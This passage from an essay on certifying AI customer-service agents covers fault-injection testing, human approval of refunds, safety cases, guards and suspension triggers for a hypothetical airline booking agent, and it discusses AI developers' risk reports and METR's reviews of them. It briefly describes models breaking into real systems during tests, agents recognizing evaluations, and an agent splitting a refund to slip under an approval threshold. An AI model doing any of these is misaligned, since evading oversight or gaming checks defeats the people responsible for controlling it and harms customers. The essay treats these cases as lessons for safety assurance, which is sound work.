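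The limits can come from an overall budget, as they do in aviation. Levy and Perl multiply each condition's permitted failure rate by its frequency and require the sum to stay within a total. Suppose the airline will accept 45 harmful responses to timeouts a year. It could allow harmful responses to 1% of its 4,000 search timeouts, or 40, and to 1% of its 500 payment timeouts, or 5. The airline makes its trade-offs when it divides the budget. After that, an agent that does better than required on searches is still not allowed extra double charges.

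For the booking agent, it makes sense to set a limit for each condition that could injure someone or cause a very large loss, and to use a harm-weighted score for everything else.

### Four more objections

Greater capability doesn't yet remove the need for a separate off-nominal track. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is also reliable, but they point out that short of that limit, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which its owner can identify and assign to staff, while the other fails on different tasks each time. Their argument holds but concedes too much, because an agent that completes every routine task may still pay twice when a tool breaks. The fault-injection studies also found that routine scores are a poor guide to choosing between strong agents. If capability does eventually remove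 the problem, new agents will pass the off-nominal track easily and approvers can shorten it.

**The line between routine and off-nominal is arbitrary.** A slow payment becomes a timeout after some number of seconds that an engineer chose. That alone is harmless, as a speed limit is useful even though nothing special happens at 50 km/h. But the objection succeeds against an off-nominal track graded only on its average. About 4,000 of the airline's 5,000 off-nominal requests are search timeouts, so an agent that handled all of those and mishandled every other fault would score 80% and pass. The airline can answer the objection by setting limits for individual severe conditions, and then it hardly matters which side of the line a condition falls on. Lonkar similarly classifies each item by its use. A wrong date may be a minor error in a search index and a critical one if it determines a legal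 deadline.

**Developers will train to the fault list.** Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can optimize for reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures. Some of this training is welcome, since an agent that learns to check the ledger after every timeout is a better agent, but an agent may learn only the published cases. The airline can publish the kinds of fault, keep some test cases secret, and compare the agent's scores on published and secret cases. An agent that handles 98% of published cases and 70% of secret ones has mostly memorized the published ones. This comparison works until the secret cases leak or developers infer them from repeated attempts, so the airline has to keep writing new ones. Secret cases therefore solve only part of the problem, but routine benchmarks have the same problem, so it is no reason to prefer a single score.

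Testing off-nominal behavior costs small firms more per request. Eight conditions with 299 tests each require 2,392 tests. Running them takes about 80 hours at two minutes each, and writing them takes much longer. If each scenario takes half an hour to write at $60 an hour, writing them all costs about $72,000. That is 7 cents per request for an airline with 1,000,000 requests a year and $7 per request for one with 10,000. Shared test suites would help small firms, but they would also be easier to train on.

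A small airline has a fair argument for running fewer tests where the airline itself bears the loss. It receives only 50 off-nominal requests a year, so even a harmful response rate of 10%, which 29 clean tests can rule out, would mean at most 5 harmful responses. The argument fails where a customer could be injured, because that customer would face ten times the risk per fault that a large airline's customers face. The objection about cost therefore stands for severe conditions, and a regulator that insists on equal protection should expect some small firms to buy approved agents instead of building their own.

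### The four possible decisions

An approver has more choices than pass and fail. Bousetouane's index sorts agents into four bands: blocked, not ready, ready with caveats, and ready. Missing evidence counts against release, so a developer gains nothing by leaving out a test. "Ready with caveats" covers two quite different decisions, so there are four decisions in all.

The approver can **approve** the system for its whole intended use if it meets every limit.

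They can **approve the agent for a narrower use** if its failures are confined to a function it doesn't need. Levy and Perl suggest certifying the parts of a domain where the evidence is sufficient and openly marking the rest as uncertified. The restriction has to be enforceable, so removing an agent's access to the refund tool is stronger than telling it not to issue refunds.

They can **approve it with a fallback** if something else can stop the harm in time. The fallback might be a payment system that blocks refunds larger than the ticket price, or an employee who confirms certain actions. OpenAI's developer documentation describes how to build in human approval. When an agent tries to cancel an order, for example, the run pauses until a person approves or rejects the call. Amazon Web Services recommends letting agents read data without approval, having one reviewer approve low-risk changes,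 and setting stricter approval for financial transactions and deletions.

Otherwise they should **refuse**. This is the right decision when the harm is severe and no fallback could act in time. Approval steps catch harmful actions but not omissions. If an agent changes a flight and ignores the customer's chest pain, it makes no dangerous tool call that an approval step could pause. The airline would need separate software to monitor customers' messages for medical emergencies, and would have to test that software too.

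### System B after 299 clean trials

Suppose the airline runs System B through 299 independent trials drawn from its usual mix of off-nominal conditions. The agent leaves some tasks unfinished and stops needlessly in others, but none of its responses is harmful. By the zero-failure formula, the airline can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of responses are harmful. With 5,000 off-nominal requests a year, that still allows up to 50 harmful responses.

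Whether 50 harmful responses are acceptable depends on how many involve large refunds. In this example, the airline makes 5,000 large refunds a year, of which 200 meet an off-nominal condition. A harmful response costs $5,000 on average if it involves a large refund and $100 otherwise. The airline decided in advance to accept losses of up to $50,000 a year. The trials cannot rule out that all 50 harmful responses would involve large refunds, which would cost $250,000. On this evidence, the airline cannot approve System B without conditions.

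Now suppose an employee has to approve every large refund, including routine ones, because an agent that has missed a fault will not flag its own refund as unusual. Each approval takes six minutes and costs $6, which adds up to $30,000 a year. If employees catch 90% of the harmful refunds, at most 5 of the 50 get through, and the largest plausible loss falls to $25,000.

| Decision | Largest plausible loss from the agent | Added staff cost | Within the $50,000 limit? |
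|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | $250,000 | None | No |
| Approve without large refunds | $5,000 | $75,000 | Yes |
| Approve, with staff confirming large refunds | $25,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| Refuse | None | Staff handle all 1,000,000 requests | Yes |

The second row uses an assumed cost of $15 for an employee to handle a large refund from start to finish. Human approval is the cheapest decision that meets the limit.

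This conclusion depends on employees catching 90% of harmful refunds. If they caught only half, the possible loss would be $125,000 and the airline would have to choose another option. They must catch at least 80% to stay within the limit. The airline can check this by planting false refunds among the real ones and blocking payment on the false ones. If it plants 14 and employees catch them all, it can be 95% confident that they catch more than 80%, provided that the planted refunds are as hard to spot as real mistakes.

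Approval may also turn out to be unnecessary. The rule for when a handover is worthwhile applies here too, and Lonkar's version of it also allows for reviewers' mistakes. Review pays when

probability of an error without review > probability of an error after review + cost of review ÷ loss from an error.

Here the cost of review divided by the loss is 6 ÷ 5,000, or 0.12%. Since employees miss a tenth of the errors, review pays if the agent would otherwise mishandle more than about 0.13% of large refunds, or 7 a year. The trials show only that the yearly number is probably below 50 and could be zero, so the $30,000 is best seen as insurance against an error rate the airline does not yet know. Employees can also reject correct refunds, which Lonkar would count as errors after review.

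The airline could instead run more trials. The $50,000 limit corresponds to 10 harmful large refunds, or 0.2% of off-nominal requests, and 1,497 clean trials would support that rate. The additional 1,198 trials would cost about $36,000 at $30 each, slightly more than one year of staff approvals. The airline should pay for them if it expects to use the same version of System B for several years, but staff approval is cheaper if it expects a new version every few months, because each version would need new trials.

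The airline also has to plan for surges in approvals. Five thousand approvals a year is about 14 a day, but a storm that cancels hundreds of flights could produce 2,000 in one day. At six minutes each, that is 200 hours of work, or a full day for 25 employees. AWS lists approval steps without time limits or fallbacks among common mistakes, because agents stall when no reviewer is available. Refunds awaiting approval should stay unpaid, and employees should not rush to clear the queue, since the calculation assumes that they catch 90% of the harmful refunds.

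### When a separate track is not worth its cost

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements increase with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone. Coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review their code.

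Suppose the airline also has an AI tool that drafts replies to questions about seats and meals, and an employee reads each draft before sending it. The tool writes 10,000 drafts a year, and 50 of them involve an off-nominal condition such as an outdated seat map. If a wrong reply costs $20 in goodwill, the airline would lose at most $1,000 a year from these conditions, even if the tool got all 50 wrong and employees caught none of the errors. That loss is too small to justify a $72,000 off-nominal track. A few dozen fault tests, reported next to the routine score without a pass mark, would be enough to reveal a gross defect.

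The low stakes matter more in this example than the employee's review. Levy and Perl cite research showing that people who oversee large numbers of automated decisions tend to trust the machine too much. Quiet faults make this worse because a draft based on an outdated record reads just like a correct one, and an employee would have to open the record to notice. If the same tool drafted advice on carrying oxygen cylinders or traveling after surgery, the airline would need to test it under faults even if an employee read every word.

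## Writing the safety case and keeping the approval valid

Suppose the airline chooses System B and has employees approve every large refund. The airline should be able to explain that decision to someone who wasn't involved in it, and to notice when the reasons for it are no longer true. A safety case sets out those reasons so that other people can check them.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

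A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the agent responds harmfully to fewer than 1% of off-nominal requests". The evidence for it might be 299 trials without a harmful response. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here it consists of the zero-failure formula and the premises that the trials are independent and resemble what customers will encounter. A good case also records doubts, which are reasons the claim could be false even if the evidence is accurate. For example, the agent may have recognized the trials as tests. Each doubt stays open until more evidence resolves it or the approver accepts it in writing.

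In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) welcome recent work that makes AI more reliable but argue that it does not amount to assurance, which requires a justified claim that failures will stay below some bound. A developer who reports that a new agent makes half as many mistakes as the old one has not made such a claim.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses this structure. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) makes eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claim 3, which has four narrower claims beneath it, is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Claim 7, that "threat modeling is sufficient", concerns whether the list of dangers is complete. The doubts Anthropic records under "Limitations" include the possibilities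 that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale and that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

### The airline's case

The airline's top claim might be that version 12 of the agent, with its current instructions, tools and permissions, is acceptably safe when it changes, cancels and refunds tickets for adults on the airline's own flights, provided that an employee approves every large refund. The case has one branch for routine work and another for off-nominal conditions, and the top claim holds only if every claim in both branches holds. The figures are invented.

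| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | At least 95% of requests end correctly | 970 of 1,000 sampled requests | The sample contains few group bookings |
| Routine | Fewer than 1% of requests go to staff needlessly | 4 of the same 1,000 | Employees disagree about which handovers were needless |
| Off-nominal | Fewer than 1% of responses are harmful | 299 injected trials, none harmful | The agent may have recognized the trials as tests |
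| Off-nominal | Employees catch at least 80% of harmful large refunds | They caught all 14 planted refunds | Real mistakes may be harder to spot |
| Off-nominal | The payment system blocks second charges and refunds above the ticket price | It blocked 2,995 attempts of each kind | Nobody has tried refunds in the form of vouchers |
| Off-nominal | The agent mishandles fewer than 1% of medical emergencies, and of requests to book a child traveling alone | 299 varied conversations of each kind, none mishandled | Real customers may describe symptoms more vaguely |

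The argument about money combines two of these claims. At the highest rate of harmful responses and the lowest catch rate that the evidence allows, the airline could lose $50,000 a year, which is exactly its limit. Writing out the argument shows that the case has no margin.

### One false assumption

Both branches assume that customers will use the version that was tested, that next year's requests will resemble this year's, and that the test copy of the payment system behaves like the live one.

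Suppose the last assumption is false because an engineer switched on the block against excess refunds in the copy but forgot to in the live system. The agent tends to resend a refund request when the reply is slow. In the copy, the block stops the second request, the ledger shows one refund, and the tester marks the run as correct. In the live system, the customer gets two refunds. The routine score, the 299 fault trials and the tests of the block accurately record what happened in the copy, but none of them now supports its claim. Another 10,000 tests in the copy would not reveal the error, but an employee could find it in a few minutes by trying to refund a personal ticket twice in the live system.

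A shared assumption also makes two branches much weaker together than they look. If an assessor gives each branch an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. If both also depend on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance rises to about 10%.

The incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems had this structure. According to Anthropic, the same evaluation partner built the tests in all four cases, and each time the testers wrongly assumed that the model had no internet access.

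### Trusting the agent or guarding it

The airline can support its claims about harm by collecting evidence that the agent itself behaves well, or by surrounding the agent with checks that limit the damage when it behaves badly. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first approach the trustworthiness perspective and the second the dependability perspective.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to start from dependability. Engineers of critical systems have traditionally relied on fault avoidance, building a system so carefully that it has almost no faults. To justify that approach, they need a near-complete understanding of how the system works, because testing alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding currently infeasible for machine learning, whose inner workings emerge from training. They therefore recommend fault tolerance, in which simpler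 components called guards monitor the AI and catch its errors before they cause harm. If a guard also fails, the remaining strategy is to manage the failure and recover from it.

For double charges, the airline can follow this advice almost completely by assuming that the agent tries to charge twice after every one of the year's 500 payment timeouts. The payment system blocked all 2,995 attempted second charges, so its failure rate is probably below 0.1%, which means at most one double charge every two years on average. The attempts must include timeouts that leave no record of the first charge.

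The customer with chest pain is harder to guard for, because no simple rule can recognize every description of a medical emergency. The guard would have to be another AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same difficulty with driverless cars, where a guard needs machine learning to detect other vehicles. They suggest layers, in which simpler or differently designed systems check the first guard, down to conventional software that engineers can fully assure. For the airline, the bottom layer might be a search for phrases such as "chest pain" and "can't breathe". It would raise many false alarms and miss unusual wording, so the safety case must still rely partly on the agent to notice emergencies, and the 299 conversations have to justify that reliance.

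Guarding the agent does not remove the hazards that STPA looks for, which can arise even when every component works as specified. Bloomfield and Rushby write that such failures often come from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. The airline would do this if it left out the partner airline that can change its tickets.

### A runway alignment system

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) works out what such an argument might look like in aviation. The FAA sponsored the study, but it is not agency policy, and the system is hypothetical. After touchdown, three cameras photograph the runway. A neural network for each camera estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its angle relative to that line, and a flight computer combines the estimates to steer the aircraft. The team assumed that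 a failure could be catastrophic, which puts the software in Level A.

They argue for safety from three properties, each with premises that an applicant must support with evidence.

| Property | Claim | What the premises require | Relevant material in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written requirements capture what the users want | Complete, verifiable requirements and training data that fit the operating conditions | A hazard assessment and sample requirements |
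| Correctness | The network meets its requirements | Sound training, and a final check on data kept separate from development | Error figures for four lighting conditions |
| Innocuity | Nothing else in the component has an unacceptable effect | A requirement that mitigates every failure condition, in the component or downstream | A rule for when the flight computer must announce a failure |

Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network, because engineers cannot tell which requirement a given part of it serves. Paul and colleagues instead ask the applicant to list every way the component could contribute to harm and to mitigate each one. If the list is complete, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm. They concede in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove.

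They do not prescribe how to support the premises, and their own materials show how much work that would take. The sample requirements cover computing the angle but omit the distance, although the aircraft needs both. The images come from one simulated runway and a camera on the right wing, but the design also uses cameras on the nose and left wing. The network's error at night is four to six times its error in the other conditions. The flight computer must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles, but three networks with the same training could misread a dark runway in the same way, and their agreement would prevent the announcement. These gaps are not serious faults in a study of method, and a reviewer can find them quickly because the premises are explicit. The airline could borrow the rule on separate data, so that the people who tune the agent never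 see the cases that decide its approval.

### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

Developers usually write the safety case after they have built the product and want to sell it. The best-known example of what can go wrong is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In effect, they took its good record in routine flight as evidence that it would be safe when something failed. They treated the case as paperwork and missed the danger.

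In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that agrees with them. She recommends that they look for ways it is unsafe. The airline could pay a second team to write the opposing case, with the same access to the agent and a reward for each claim it defeats. The airline should also set its limits before testing begins and report every series of tests, including abandoned ones.

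Another remedy is to publish criticism of the safety case alongside it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not negligible, and Anthropic released one internal and one independent review with it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) calls for developers to disclose more of the underlying evidence. Cotra argues that AI companies do not make standardized claims that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests. An auditor who checks a vague claim against undisclosed evidence can offer little more than a second opinion.

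### Who should judge the case

Government authorities will judge manufacturers' safety cases under UN Regulation No. 185, but no such authority exists for the booking agent or for most AI models. Developers of advanced models have turned to outside evaluators such as the nonprofit METR.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's August report. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think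 the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An assessor who sees only the published case may therefore reach a more favorable verdict than the full evidence supports.

The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms for a six-person METR team, including employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto the team's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

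The first results, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), show the limits of this access. The evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR lists what it had to leave out, so readers know where they are relying on its judgment.

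SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed such ties and its use of a shared research center that hosts some staff from AI labs. The objection about authority is the strongest, because METR can only publish, whereas a bank examiner's power comes from the state. Outside scrutiny can still be useful without that power. While assembling material to share with METR, Anthropic discovered the transcripts that its first search for break-ins had missed.

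The airline can give its own assessor more authority than METR has. The assessor should not report to the team that launches the agent. They should choose some of the tests, see the full logs, and be able to refuse approval without the sales department's consent.

### When a more capable model replaces the old one

An approval that relies on a system's limited capabilities is no longer valid once those capabilities grow. Suppose the old booking agent never bypassed staff approval because it could not find a way to. A more capable model, trying to help a customer quickly, might split a $2,000 refund into four $500 payments, each below the approval threshold. The payment system would not block them because the total does not exceed the ticket price. Even if the new model scored higher on every routine test, the original reason for believing that employees see every large refund would no longer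 hold.

The airline should therefore note what each claim about harm relies on.

| Basis of the claim | Airline example | After a model upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unable to cause the harm | It has never found a way around staff approval | The claim lapses until new tests support it |
| The model chooses not to cause the harm | It checks the ledger before paying again | Repeat the fault trials |
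| Something else prevents the harm | The payment system rejects a second charge | The evidence stands if the guard is unchanged, but test whether the new model can get around it |

Developers' own cases already state such limits. The argument in the February edition of Anthropic's risk report covers Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model", according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, so it could not support approval of a stronger successor. METR thought the edition did not adequately support its conclusion even for those models. In its review of the August edition, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The August edition covers models as of July 15, and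 Anthropic released Opus 5 after that date.

A review can also go out of date when the document it covers changes. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it specified that it had read the February 11 version and promised an updated review if later changes materially affected its opinion. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising than assessing a single model at release.

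### Comparing events in service with the case

Between assessments, the airline has to check whether its assumptions still hold. For each off-nominal event, its log should record the condition; the versions of the model, instructions and tools; what the tools returned; what the agent did; and the outcome. Events that match no listed condition need their own category, because they show where the hazard analysis was incomplete.

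The safety case is based on an assumed rate of 500 payment timeouts a year, or about 42 a month. At that rate, only about 1 month in 300 would have more than 60 timeouts, so the airline can treat 61 in a month as a sign that the assumption is wrong. If a new provider raised the rate tenfold, the airline would log 61 timeouts in about five days.

Outcomes need a similar comparison. If the agent responds harmfully to exactly 1% of off-nominal requests, the most the case allows, the airline should expect to see about four harmful responses a month. It would see ten or more in only about one month in a hundred, so ten would be good evidence against the claim. Two or three would be consistent with the claim but wouldn't confirm it, because quiet faults may have caused harm that nobody noticed.

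The log should also record second charges that the payment system blocks. They cost nothing, but a rise from 5 to 40 a month would show that the agent had changed or was meeting more faults. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of near-miss detection for systems whose failures would be too serious to learn from afterwards.

### Repeating tests after a change

If the airline changes the model, it must repeat both tracks, because all the evidence about the agent's behavior concerns the old model. Changing the instructions can matter almost as much. In the ToolMaze experiments, adding one warning nearly doubled Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score under faults, and a careless edit could presumably have the opposite effect. When the instructions change, the airline should repeat the fault trials and a sample of routine requests.

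If a tool changes, the airline should repeat every condition that involves it, even if only the wording of its messages is new. If the agent gains a new permission, the airline should revisit the hazard analysis before any testing. For example, if the agent is now allowed to issue travel vouchers, none of the old trials covers the risk that it issues the same voucher twice.

A model's provider can update the model or the software around it without notice. The airline should require a fixed version in its contract and run 30 fault scenarios every night as a check. If an update made the agent mishandle 10% of such scenarios, the first night's run would have a 96% chance of revealing the problem. The chance falls to 26% if the update made it mishandle only 1%, so the nightly run cannot replace the full series.

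### When to suspend the agent

The airline should write its triggers into the case before launch, when nobody has yet had to defend a particular incident.

| Trigger | Immediate action |
|---|---|
| The agent ignores one medical emergency or books one child to travel alone | Suspend the agent |
| One refund exceeds the ticket price, or one second charge goes through | Remove the agent's access to payments and refunds |
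| More than 60 payment timeouts occur in a month | Send all payments to staff and recalculate the risk |
| Ten harmful responses occur in a month, or losses reach $25,000 in a year | Have staff approve every refund |
| The model, instructions, tools or permissions change without new tests | Restore the tested version, or suspend the agent if that is impossible |

The first trigger is stricter than the statistics require. If 20 customers a year mention a medical emergency and the agent mishandles 1% of them, the airline has an 18% chance of at least one failure in a year, so a single case does not refute the claim. The airline should stop anyway, because the next customer could die while it collects more data.

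To suspend the agent, an airline needs a named manager who can order the suspension at any hour and enough employees to take over the work. The agent handles about 2,740 requests a day. At six minutes each, those requests would take about 34 employees working eight hours. An airline without those employees will be tempted to keep a faulty agent running, so it should arrange cover in advance and, where it can, suspend individual functions instead of the whole agent.

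Before restoring the agent, the airline should identify the cause of the failure and correct the safety case, and the agent should pass new trials of the condition in which it failed. A period without failures is not enough, because refunds in the wrong currency occur only about ten times a year. Roughly 43% of months contain none, so those months don't show whether the agent can handle them.
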